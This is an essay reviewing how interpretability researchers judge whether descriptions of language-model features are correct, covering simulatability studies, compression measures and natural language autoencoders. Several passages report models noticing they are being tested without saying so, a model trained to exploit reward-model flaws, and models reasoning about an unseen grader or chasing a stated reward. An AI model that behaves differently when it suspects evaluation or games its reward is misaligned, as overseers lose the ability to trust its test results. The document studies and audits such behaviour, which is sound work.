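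A newer study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), gives better evidence of the gap. Its 28 participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a variant of the question. For example, if the question was whether a cheetah could outrun a car, the variant might ask about a sports car. In one phase, participants also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

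With the explanations, participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700. Hong and Roth call the gain in accuracy modest, which is fair, but confidence rose far out of proportion to it.

The participants' written reasons indicate that explanations worked best when they stated a criterion that also answered the new question. Others gave a vivid detail that was irrelevant to it. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth call such explanations persuasive but not diagnostic, and found that some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of one.

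Automated labels have the same weakness, because a language model writes them too. If the engineer reads the label "requests for dangerous instructions" and feels that she understands the feature, that feeling is very little evidence that she does.

### True descriptions that get in the way

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues provide the clearest case of accurate descriptions failing to help people. In four experiments with 3,800 participants in total, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model, which multiplied facts about each apartment by fixed weights and added the results. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight facts. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. Both versions predicted the same price for nearly every apartment, so the groups differed only in how much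 of the model they could see.

In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at guessing its predictions. People who saw the weights of the eight-fact model were worst, even compared with people who saw no weights. Yet the eight weights described the model completely and exactly, so anyone with a calculator could have used them to work out every prediction.

Seeing the weights also made it harder to catch the model's mistakes. Both versions added 350,000 dollars per bathroom, so they priced a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms 700,000 dollars above the same apartment with one bathroom, which is far too much. Participants who could see the weights, and therefore the source of the error, corrected it less than those who couldn't. The result held up in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

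This is probably because the weights distracted people. In the last experiment, some participants also saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. In another experiment, participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its errors better than participants shown the weights in the first two experiments.

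This is awkward for the pragmatist, because the weights described the model equally well in every experiment and only the rest of the page changed. If correctness were usefulness, adding a note about bathrooms to the page would have made the same weights a better description of the model. A pragmatist could reply that only usefulness under good conditions counts, but would then have to say which conditions are good, and the obvious answer is those in which people aren't misled about the model.

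The experiments also show that usefulness depends on the task. The two-fact display helped people predict the model's output but made them worse at correcting its mistakes. It didn't change how closely they followed the model's advice on ordinary apartments, although on average they would have done better by accepting that advice.

### Language models in place of people

Human studies are slow, so researchers have started to give simulation tests to language models instead, but models aren't a safe substitute for people. Hong and Roth also gave their questions to two language models. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15, compared with 2 for people. Some of that gap may be an artefact, since the models could apparently decline to guess and the explanations may have made them guess more often. But on the questions that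 people also answered, the judge model agreed with them only about 60 percent of the time, where chance agreement would be 50 percent.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, studied how such a simulator uses explanations to predict the outputs of a text classifier, for instance one that guesses a person's profession from a short biography. As in Hase and Bansal's tests, the classifier is wrong on half of the test texts. The explanations helped three of the four simulators they tried, but only slightly.

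Given only the task and the names of the classes, without any explanation, the simulators still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. A simulator that always gave the right answer would score 0.5, because the classifier is right on half of the texts. To reach 0.7, it must also reproduce at least 0.2 / 0.5, or 40 percent, of the classifier's errors. The simulators had no information about those errors, so presumably the same texts were hard for both models. Explanations helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator couldn't solve the task on its own.

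To try to prevent this, an earlier version of the test replaced the class names with "Class_0", "Class_1" and so on, so that the simulator would need the explanations. Poché and colleagues showed that this safeguard fails by testing a sham method whose entire explanation of a prediction is the name of the predicted class. For a biography assigned to Class_0, the explanation is "surgeon". The simulator can learn from this what Class_0 stands for, but not how the classifier reached its decision. The sham method scored higher than every real method in the comparison.

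So a description can be the most useful one available for predicting what a model will do, even if it contains no information about how the model works. The sham works only because of how the researchers set up the test, and they recommend including it as a baseline in future tests. But a real label could score well in the same way, by reminding its reader of something about the task.

### From whole decisions to single components

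The natural way to test whether a neuron's label is useful to people is to ask them to predict the neuron's activations from it, as the five medical experts did with features of a search model. Asking them to predict the model's answers would be a poor test, because even a perfect label for one neuron among hundreds of thousands would hardly improve anyone's guess about the next word. The usefulness standard therefore differs from the first standard only in requiring that the reader be a person.

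The requirement matters because a scorer model and a person may get different things from the same words. One of Poché and colleagues' explanation methods splits a classifier's activations into SAE features and labels each important one. The labels were either lists of words, such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", or descriptions written by a language model. The lists gave significantly better scores in five of six prompt formats. A person might well prefer the written descriptions, so the scorer model's results don't settle which kind of label is more useful to people.

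The same experiments show again that people's success on a task is no evidence about a label if they can do the task without it. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, the SAE's label for the dentist class was the list above. An older method of splitting up activations produced a component labelled "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor", which counted against the dentist class. Although the two labels were very different, the simulator averaged 0.712 with both methods.

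Paulo and colleagues collected human ratings of the labels. People read a label next to a passage and judged whether the label was unrelated to the text, was vaguely related, was incomplete but present in the text, or described the activation of the tokens. The ratings covered 81 labels and 700 passages, with at least five passages for each feature. The researchers then compared each feature's average rating with its automated scores using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the labels in the same order.

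| Automated test | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

With only 81 labels, the difference between 0.69 and 0.60 could easily be due to chance, but the gap between the top three tests and the bottom two is probably real. The results are encouraging for anyone who wants to replace human raters with fuzzing, which is much cheaper.

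They are less encouraging as evidence of correctness, because the four verdicts suit passages on which the feature is active. For the feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", a rater should give the label "the word 'stop'" the top mark on every activating passage. The label's error shows up only in passages where "stop" appears and the feature is inactive. Ratings like these measure whether a label fits the passages the rater sees, so they are closer to measuring plausibility than simulatability, and an automated test that misses the same errors can agree with them.

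Paulo and colleagues also believe that shorter labels are generally more useful, though they don't include length in any of their scores. Usefulness can conflict with accuracy here. Even if a label needs eleven exceptions to be true, a person scanning a thousand labels will get more from a version without them.

### Labels at work

The ideal test for tasks would be Doshi-Velez and Kim's most demanding level of evaluation, where people who audit or repair models do that work with and without the descriptions. Shone and Dunlap come fairly close, since they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours using neurons chosen partly by their descriptions. But the neurons were also chosen on other grounds, so it is hard to know how much the descriptions contributed.

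A test based on Hase and Bansal's design could show whether labels help auditors find a model's hidden behaviour. One group would get the features with their labels and activating passages, a second would get the features with the passages alone, and a third would get the passages with labels shuffled among the features. Suppose 12 of 20 auditors in the first group find the behaviour, compared with 11 of 20 in the second and 4 of 20 in the third. The labels would then add almost nothing to the passages, though wrong labels would do real harm. If only 4 of 20 in the second group found it, the first group's advantage would come from the labels. Doshi-Velez and Kim would add a fourth group with labels written by people, to measure how much a good label could help.

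Even if the group given labels clearly did better, that would be evidence about the catalogue as a whole rather than about each label. The result of an audit depends on only a few features, so the labels for the others could be nonsense.

### The turn towards practical value

Two of the leading interpretability teams now judge their work more by its uses. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks towards directly solving problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. The team now concentrates more on research likely to help with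 safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science.

Lindsey's reasons are practical. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so researchers can't rely as much on reading it and need ways to monitor the models' activations. Claude and other models have also taken unwanted actions against real people and computer systems, and someone has to investigate why.

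A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that it is nearly impossible to foresee how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. People can reasonably disagree about this objection to choosing research by its expected uses. The example also bears on the pragmatist argument, because Darwin's theory was true before anyone found an application for it.

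Neither team's change of direction implies that a description is correct because it is useful. If anything, the new work depends more on faithfulness. If investigators misidentify why a model attacked a computer system, their investigation has failed even if everyone is satisfied with the report, because the real cause may still be present in the next model.

Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes a case where Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to show no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but had detected that it was being tested. Suppose researchers find a feature labelled "awareness of being tested", suppress it and run the tests again, and the model still behaves well. This result should reassure them if the label is correct. But if the feature responds only to the formatting of test questions, the model may still be detecting the test, and its good behaviour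 is very weak evidence. The researchers would see the same behaviour in both cases, so they would also have to check whether the model could still tell tests from ordinary use.

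## Correctness as compression

The fourth standard counts the bits needed to record a neuron's activity, so it requires neither human readers nor interventions. If a label captures a real pattern in that activity, anyone who has the label can record the activity in fewer bits, because they don't have to write out what they can predict from the label.

Researchers have used this idea of a short code for three purposes: to shorten the record of when a component is active, to tell one component from another, and to rebuild a whole activation vector from a text description of it. A description can succeed at one and fail at another.

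### Shortening the record

Suppose a feature is active on 10 of the 1,000 tokens in a small corpus, and a researcher wants to tell a colleague which 10. The colleague has the corpus and knows how many active tokens to expect. The message has to single out one set of 10 tokens from all the possible sets, which takes

$$\log_2 \binom{1000}{10} \approx 78 \text{ bits}$$

Now the researcher also sends a label. The colleague finds 20 tokens in the corpus that fit it, including all 10 active ones. Specifying which 10 of those 20 are active takes about 17.5 bits, so the label saves about 60 bits, not counting the bits needed to send the label itself. If each word takes 10 bits, enough to choose it from a vocabulary of 1,024, a 3-word label takes 30 bits and is worth sending. A 12-word label that narrows the tokens down equally well takes 120 bits, so sending the bare list would take fewer bits.

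The researcher pays for the words only once, however, while the saving grows with the corpus:

| Tokens in the corpus | Active tokens | Bits without a label | Bits with a label, not counting its words | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 78 | 17.5 | 60 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 158 | 37 | 121 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 803 | 196 | 607 |

The 12-word label breaks even at about 2,000 tokens. Statisticians call the general principle, choosing the explanation with the smallest total, minimum description length.

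This way of scoring catches errors that the usual tests miss. If a label fits 200 tokens instead of 20, the rest of the message takes 54 bits, and even a 3-word label no longer shortens the total message. If one of the active tokens doesn't fit the label, the researcher has to locate it among the other 980, which takes about 10 bits. Nobody needs to pick out hard negatives, because every token in the corpus counts. Description length also penalizes the irrelevant detail in "active on French text that contains vowels", which barely affects a test of prediction. The last three words add 30 bits to the label but barely shorten the rest of the message.

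The same arithmetic can favour a false label. Suppose a corpus contains 100 words starting with S, one of which is "short", and the feature is active on all of them except "short". With the false label "words starting with S", recording which of the 100 was inactive takes about 6.6 bits. Adding "except 'short'" to the label takes 20, so the false label needs fewer bits in total. If ten of the 100 words are "short", recording them takes 44 bits, and the true label needs fewer. The result depends on how often "short" appears in the corpus, even though the feature behaves the same way in both cases.

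A defender could base the verdict on an unlimited amount of text, but then the length of the label would stop mattering. As long as "short" keeps turning up, the exception would eventually save more bits than it adds, and so would any other lasting improvement in accuracy, however many words it takes. The best label would then be the one that leaves the fewest bits of error, which is the first standard with a different scoring rule. Brevity matters only while data are scarce, when preferring shorter labels helps avoid ones that fit by coincidence. Like the first standard, this one can't be used to tell whether the model uses a component.

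### Compressing with features

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply description length to sparse autoencoders. They imagine sending a friend a model's activations by sending the autoencoder's decoder once, and then the active features for each token. If $L_0$ of the $D$ features in the dictionary are active and each activation takes $B$ bits, the cost per token is at most about

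$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

because the sender has to specify both which features are active and how strongly. A published autoencoder for GPT-2 has 25,000 features, of which about 65 are active at once. At 7 bits per activation, that comes to 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending the layer's 768 raw numbers. The comparison flatters the autoencoder somewhat, as Ayonrinde and colleagues admit, because its reconstruction captures only 93 percent of the variance.

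They also consider a dictionary with one feature for every possible passage of 128 tokens. This is as sparse as possible because only one feature is active at a time. But identifying that feature takes about 2,000 bits, so an autoencoder can be too sparse by this measure. (They report 13,993 bits, apparently because they multiplied by a 7-bit term instead of adding it.)

The measure can also be used to decide when a feature should split. Suppose two concepts, A and B, each occur on 10 percent of tokens, independently of each other. An autoencoder could have one feature for each, or it could have three: "A only", "B only" and "both". Three features are always sparser, since only one is active when both concepts occur. But if the sender encodes each feature separately, two features take 0.938 bits per token and three take 0.954, so splitting makes the description longer. If the concepts occur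 together on 8 percent of tokens, the three features take only 0.685 bits, and splitting makes the description shorter. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the autoencoder that gave the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes. Sparser autoencoders had features that resembled whole digits from the data, and denser ones had small fragments.

None of this shows whether a label is correct. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the features themselves as the explanation, and acknowledge that putting them into words is a further step. They also require more than compression: people must be able to understand each feature without knowing which others are active. A compressed description can be unreadable, as a zip file is. Their results are better evidence for choosing which dictionary of features to label than for choosing the labels.

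Counting each word as 10 bits was also a choice, and a different vocabulary would give different totals. Goodman's "grue" raises the same objection to simplicity in general. The standard mathematical reply is that a dictionary can translate any description from one language into another, so the two lengths never differ by more than the length of the dictionary. This reply works well for large bodies of data but is almost useless for a single label. If a label takes 30 bits, a dictionary of a few hundred bits allows a difference large enough to reverse any ranking.

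The reply is stronger for a whole catalogue of features than for a single feature. Suppose 50 features respond to a category whose English description is six words long. Spelling it out each time takes 3,000 bits, but defining a new word once and using it 50 times takes 560. Judging the whole catalogue therefore removes some of the advantage of categories that happen to have an English name, and brings the standard close to Kitcher's idea of unification. But Ayonrinde and colleagues' totals depend on how precisely they round each activation and on the coding scheme, so description length can rank explanations only once everyone agrees on a code.

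### Telling components apart

A label can compress a feature's activations well without identifying which feature it describes. McCann found only 235 different labels among 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that researchers had labelled by hand. About 82 percent of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features, at 18 places in the two models.

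Picking one feature out of 722 takes $\log_2 722$, or 9.50 bits. If $n_a$ features share the label $a$, knowing the label leaves $\log_2 n_a$ bits undecided, so on average the labels supply

$$\log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a$$

bits, where $N$ is the number of features. For these features the average is 6.65 bits. The missing 2.85 bits amount to a choice among about seven features. "Plural nouns" does much worse, because it supplies only 2.84 bits and leaves 6.66 undecided.

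These figures probably exaggerate the problem for a typical dictionary. Nearly all of the most common labels, such as "plural animate nouns" and "promotes singular verbs", concern grammatical number, so the features came from a narrow range of subjects. McCann expects automated labels to collide even more, reasoning that there are far fewer short phrases than features, but hasn't measured this. Three words at 10 bits each provide 30 bits, or about a billion combinations, and naming one feature in a million takes only 20 bits. Most of those combinations are nonsense, but collisions still seem more likely to come from explainers writing generic phrases than from a shortage of short ones.

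Ordinary detection tests can't reveal a collision, since they check a label against one feature at a time. McCann therefore proposes discrimination scoring, which works as follows:

1. For a labelled feature f, find the other features whose activity overlaps most with f's.
2. For each of these neighbours g, collect passages on which f is active and g is not, and passages on which g is active and f is not.
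3. Show a judge model the label and one passage of each kind, and have it estimate how likely each passage is to activate the feature.
4. Count how often the passage that activates f gets the higher estimate.

Suppose f is active on plural nouns in algebra and g on plural nouns in recipes. The label "plural nouns" fits "polynomials" and "onions" equally well, so the judge's score will be around 0.5. With "plural nouns in algebra" it should be close to 1. McCann, who hasn't yet tried the method, estimates that it would take roughly 32 times as much compute as detection. The test also can't compare the two features if g is active on all plural nouns, because there are then no passages on which f is active and g is not.

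McCann's less demanding alternative is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall to 0.009. This seems a poor idea because anyone could escape the penalty by rewording some of the labels as "nouns in the plural".

Whether a shared label is false depends on why the features share it. The label "plural nouns" would be false of the algebra feature as an input claim, because the feature is inactive on most plural nouns. McCann found some evidence of this kind of error. The labellers had added notes to 70 of the features, and 39 of the notes contained qualifications such as "mainly" or "except". But two features in different layers could both be active on all plural nouns and nothing else. The label would then be true of both, and a description could distinguish them only by mentioning their layers or their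 effects on the output.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, separates the two questions formally. One is whether a description is true of an activation. The other is how informative it is, which he measures as

$$I(c) = -\log \mu(c)$$

where $\mu(c)$ is the share of activations that the description $c$ is true of. "The model is processing text" is true of every activation, so its informativeness is zero, but it isn't false. Applied to features, the same formula gives "plural nouns" its 2.84 bits if the label is true of exactly the 101 features that have it. McCann likewise accepts that a label can be fully accurate and still collide.

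It seems best to call such a label incomplete. Someone who looks up a feature by its number in a catalogue already knows which feature it is and only wants to know what it responds to. But the shared label matters to someone who reads that a model "uses the plural nouns feature" for some task, because the phrase could refer to any of 101 features.

### Rebuilding an activation from text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) take the idea of a code furthest, by using English as the code. They describe the whole vector of activations at one token instead of a single component, but they raise the same question about what makes a description correct. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced them at Anthropic in May 2026. The method has two parts, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, both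 of which start as copies of the model under study:

1. Run the model on some text and record the activation vector $h$ at one token, in a middle or late layer.
2. Insert $h$ into the verbaliser's prompt in place of a word. The verbaliser writes a few short paragraphs, $z$, about what the vector contains.
3. Give only $z$ to the reconstructor, which has just the layers up to the one where $h$ came from. It outputs a new vector, $\hat{h}$.
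4. Reward the verbaliser with $-\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$, so that it learns to write texts from which the reconstructor can recover $h$. Train the reconstructor to reduce the same error.

Untrained copies produce nonsense, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads many passages and writes down what a model might be thinking at the end of each. The verbaliser then learns to produce these guesses from the activations. In later training, the reward does not require the verbaliser's text to be true or readable, but a penalty keeps it from drifting too far from this initial style.

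Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, FVE is 0.7. FVE was 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 for the finished NLAs.

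In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", usually with a second line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's text for the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. To test this, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the text. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added a scaled-up copy of the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation at the line break. When the scaling was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were garbled. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstructed one had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it worked consistently on the older Claude Haiku 3.5 at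 a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

An edit containing the word "mouse" might simply make "mouse" more likely, but another experiment avoids this problem. The prompt asked for an odd number but revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often, although the edit hadn't promoted any particular number. The behaviour was fragile and apparently didn't occur on Anthropic's public interface.

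NLAs have also been useful in audits. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's texts mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This led researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. NLAs also suggested that Opus 4.6 often suspected it was being tested without saying so. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and checked whether the NLA's text for any of them mentioned a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 percent of transcripts had at least one such text, and on 7 of those 10 the model's own output never expressed a suspicion.

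In a more controlled test, AI agents investigated a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Agents with an NLA could identify this root cause without access to the training data, whereas SAEs didn't reliably help. But the NLA didn't help agents find significantly more of the model's individual quirks. The result is also ambiguous as evidence that the NLA describes what is in the activations, because the verbaliser started as a copy of the model under investigation and may already have contained information about the flaws. It could then have written something true about the model that wasn't in the activation it was describing.

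Anthropic's researchers still use the method. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports cases, found with the method, in which Claude Opus 4.8 seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the texts often contain confabulations, invented details that can be checked against the original passage. One text about a passage on Korean history named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. The forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the accuracy of the Opus 4.6 NLA as 64 percent for claims about a passage's theme, 28 percent for claims about people or other entities, and 24 percent for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, which are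 more often true.

### Identifying without describing

Šekrst and Geld think the problem lies in the reward itself. They imagine an NLA text that describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state, and may be all the reconstructor needs. The second is a claim about what the state does. It raises the reward only if it moves the rebuilt vector closer to the original, and a false claim that moved the vector identically would raise the reward just as much. A high reward therefore shows that the text identifies the activation, but not that the text is true.

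The clearest evidence for them comes from *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, which had Claude write false statements about each passage for an NLA's warm start and then trained the NLA in the normal way. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary NLA, although only 0.7 percent of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6 percent for the ordinary one. Both figures are far below those for Opus 4.6, probably because the experiment used a small model and little data. But the false texts usually stayed vaguely on topic and quoted the passage's last word correctly, which may have been enough for the reconstructor.

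In the same project, the researchers added a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed to every warm-start text. Training removed it completely within 100 steps. The verbaliser had only 150 tokens, and a sentence that never varied wasted some of them. Like the penalty of 10 bits a word, this limit discourages irrelevant statements but not false ones that help the reconstructor.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims by replacing each one with a false alternative and reconstructing the activation from the edited text. For a released NLA based on Qwen2.5-7B, this made the reconstruction noticeably worse for only about 2 percent of 1,517 specific claims. The true share is probably higher, since a control test recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. Paraphrasing the text did little harm, but hiding its content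 words ruined the reconstruction, so the reconstruction score seems to depend on the text's general gist.

A successful match is therefore weak evidence that a text is accurate. Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar method, and reports in *Cycle consistent activation oracles* that a text's reconstruction picked out the right activation from 1,000 in 95.7 percent of cases. He adds that this mostly confirms that the cycle works, not that the descriptions are good. Denamganaï found the same contrast using an NLA's own reconstructor as the judge. It ranked the correct text above texts about other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but above a version with one false claim only 60.2 percent of the time. With 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 points, the second result is hardly distinguishable from chance.

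Denamganaï's second figure may underrate the reconstructor, because he assumes that whatever the NLA wrote is true, which is often wrong. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The source passage contradicted or failed to support between 76 and 93 percent of the claims, and the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the model in Denamganaï's experiment, did worst. Some of his comparisons were therefore probably between two false claims, with no right answer. An unsupported claim isn't always false of the activation, though. For example, a claim that the model will predict "rabbit" next can be true even if no rabbit appears in the passage.

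Šekrst and Geld go too far when they call the score completely insensitive to a text's claims about a state's role, since changing "reward" to "penalty" changed both the rebuilt vector and the model's behaviour. They answer, correctly, that such words affect the score only by moving the vector, but that movement can still be some evidence of truth. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from NLA texts one at a time, deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the passage hurt it more than deleting unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld take this to show that the score depends on closeness to the passage, and that true claims help more only because they tend to be closest. The data fit both readings. The effect was noisy, and the experiment didn't test claims like "the model is deciding to soften bad news", because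 all the deleted claims were about the input text.

Further training doesn't seem to make the texts more accurate, which suggests that the score doesn't strongly favour truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, and Lek and colleagues found on three open models that unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved. The texts became more informative at the same time. Given only the text from a released NLA, a judge model could pick the passage's real continuation out of ten options at least 96 percent of the time.

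The score can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The text "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities, so it saves one bit of description length. But the average of right and left is zero, the same as the average of all four directions, so the reconstructor's best guess doesn't improve and the text gets no credit.

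One remedy is to reward true claims directly. Bazzani and Mossing used a judge model to do this for claims it could verify. A short final phase of this training substantially improved accuracy, but using it throughout training made the texts vague and full of hedges, presumably because vague claims are more likely to be true. They also found that longer training for reconstruction can make texts less useful for auditing. For example, the texts became worse at revealing the reasoning behind a mathematical answer while reconstruction kept improving.

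Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't rely on the score, because they also checked each case study in some other way. They checked the planned rhyme by steering, the Russian answers by finding the training data, and a case of misreported calculation by tracing which features influenced the answer. For suspicion of being tested, they changed the conditions and checked whether the NLA's mentions of testing changed too. Making the prompts more realistic tended to reduce the mentions. Steering the model towards awareness of testing increased them, and steering it away reduced them.

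Šekrst and Geld acknowledge these checks but argue that they show only that some state differs between tests and ordinary use. That state could represent artificial-looking prompts, for example, rather than a belief about being tested. The steering experiment partly answers this objection. The researchers made the steering vector by comparing a prompt that said the model was being tested with a similar one that didn't, so artificial formatting alone wouldn't explain the result. But the steering may have put the idea of testing directly into the activations, so the experiment shows that the NLA can report the idea when it is there, not that the model has it without steering. Šekrst and Geld are also right that independent checks are hardest to find for hidden goals and deception, where auditors most need them.

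One proposed test of what an NLA text claims about a state's role is based on the rabbit experiment. A researcher would edit the claim, reconstruct a vector from each version of the text, and compare the two vectors. If they are the same, the reconstruction score gives the claim no support. If they differ, the researcher can steer the model with the difference and see whether it behaves as the claim predicts. This applies the second standard, using the reconstructor to produce the intervention.

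A related test is whether the texts help anyone predict how the model would respond to a changed prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) had an AI agent make such predictions from a transcript, with and without tools such as an NLA. Bazzani and Mossing report that NLAs gave no improvement over the transcript alone. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about how the model would have responded to a different prompt, in which case even a completely truthful description of them wouldn't have helped.

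## Components on which the standards disagree

A label can do well by one standard and badly by another. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes two such features in Gemma 2 models. Feature 9508 in layer 8 is active mostly on the word "primary", but turning it up doesn't make the model write "primary". Turning up feature 8827 in layer 22 makes the model write about hair, though the words that activate it most are not words for hair.

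Arad and colleagues scored each feature against a list of 20 tokens obtained with the logit lens. At the end of a language model, a matrix turns the final activation vector into a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies that matrix to a feature's direction, which gives the tokens the feature would promote if it acted on the output without passing through later layers. For feature 9508, the top five tokens are all spellings of "primary", and for feature 8827, they are all forms of "hair".

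The input score compares this list, $\ell$, with the text that activates the feature. Arad and colleagues took between 20 and 100 strongly activating sentences per feature and picked out the most active token in each. If $T$ is the set of those tokens, the score is

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the feature to a very high level. They then found the highest-ranked token from the list, with rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, and computed

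$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

The output score is $P$ with steering minus $P$ without it. Any token with an appreciable probability ranks near the top of a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands of tokens, so the bracketed term is nearly 1 and the score is practically a probability. Feature 8827's score of 0.81 means that the steered model gave one of the listed tokens a probability of about 81 percent.

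Neither score involves a written label, but anyone who read the two lists would label the features "primary" and "hair", so the scores roughly test those labels. The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82, because 82 percent of the tokens that most strongly activate it are on its list, and an output score of 0.000005. The input score is closer to recall than to precision, since it doesn't show whether the feature ever stays inactive on "primary". The "hair" feature has an input score of 0, but at a moderate steering strength the model continued "She saw a" with text about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

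Paulo and colleagues found a similar feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. Increasing its activation makes the model write words associated with reputation, but its inputs are hard to describe because it is active where a word about reputation is likely to come next. The feature scored only 0.6 on detection, where guessing gives 0.5 and the median feature scored 0.74. To describe such inputs accurately, an explainer has to approximate everything the model computes before layer 32, which becomes harder as models become more capable. The feature's effect on the output may stay simple even if that computation is complicated.

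The feature that is active on business competition and promotes talk of war differs from the other cases because its two labels name different topics. Gur-Arieh and colleagues present it as an illustration and give no scores for it.

| Label | Predicting activations | Predicting effects |
|---|---|---|
| "primary" | input score 0.82 | output score 0.000005 |
| "hair" | input score 0 | output score 0.81 |
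| "reputation" | no simple description of the inputs; detection score 0.6 | promotes words about reputation; no score given |
| "business competition" | fits the activating sentences; no score given | promotes talk of war instead; no score given |

The three papers don't test any of these labels against the other two standards, which are whether a label helps people do better at a task and how many bits it saves.

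### How common the disagreement is

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in every layer of two Gemma 2 models, 6,800 in all, and found that few had both high input scores and high output scores. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between.

This finding is easy to overinterpret. To score well on both measures, a feature has to be active on words from a list and also promote words from the same list. Words rarely follow themselves in ordinary text, so training is unlikely to produce a feature that is active on "hair" and promotes "hair" as the next word. A written label can cover a whole topic, though. "Hair care" would describe both the inputs and the effects of a feature that was active on "shampoo" and promoted "hair", even though the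 feature's input score would be zero.

The negative correlation that Paulo and colleagues found between fuzzing and intervention scores is also weak evidence. It was slight, and it came from layer 32. They found little correlation in early layers, where nearly all features had low intervention scores. They found little in layer 41 either, and couldn't explain why. They also scored a different label on each test.

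Gur-Arieh and colleagues scored the same written labels on both an input test and an output test, for about 12,000 features and neurons in four models. They had GPT-4o mini write labels from three kinds of evidence: the passages that most activated a feature, its logit-lens tokens, and the tokens whose scores changed most when they amplified it. For the input test, another model wrote five sentences that fit the label and five unrelated ones. The label passed if the feature was more active, on average, on the sentences that fit. For the output test, a judge read the label and three sets of texts, one written while steering the feature and two while steering other features, and had to pick the set that came from steering the labeled feature. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

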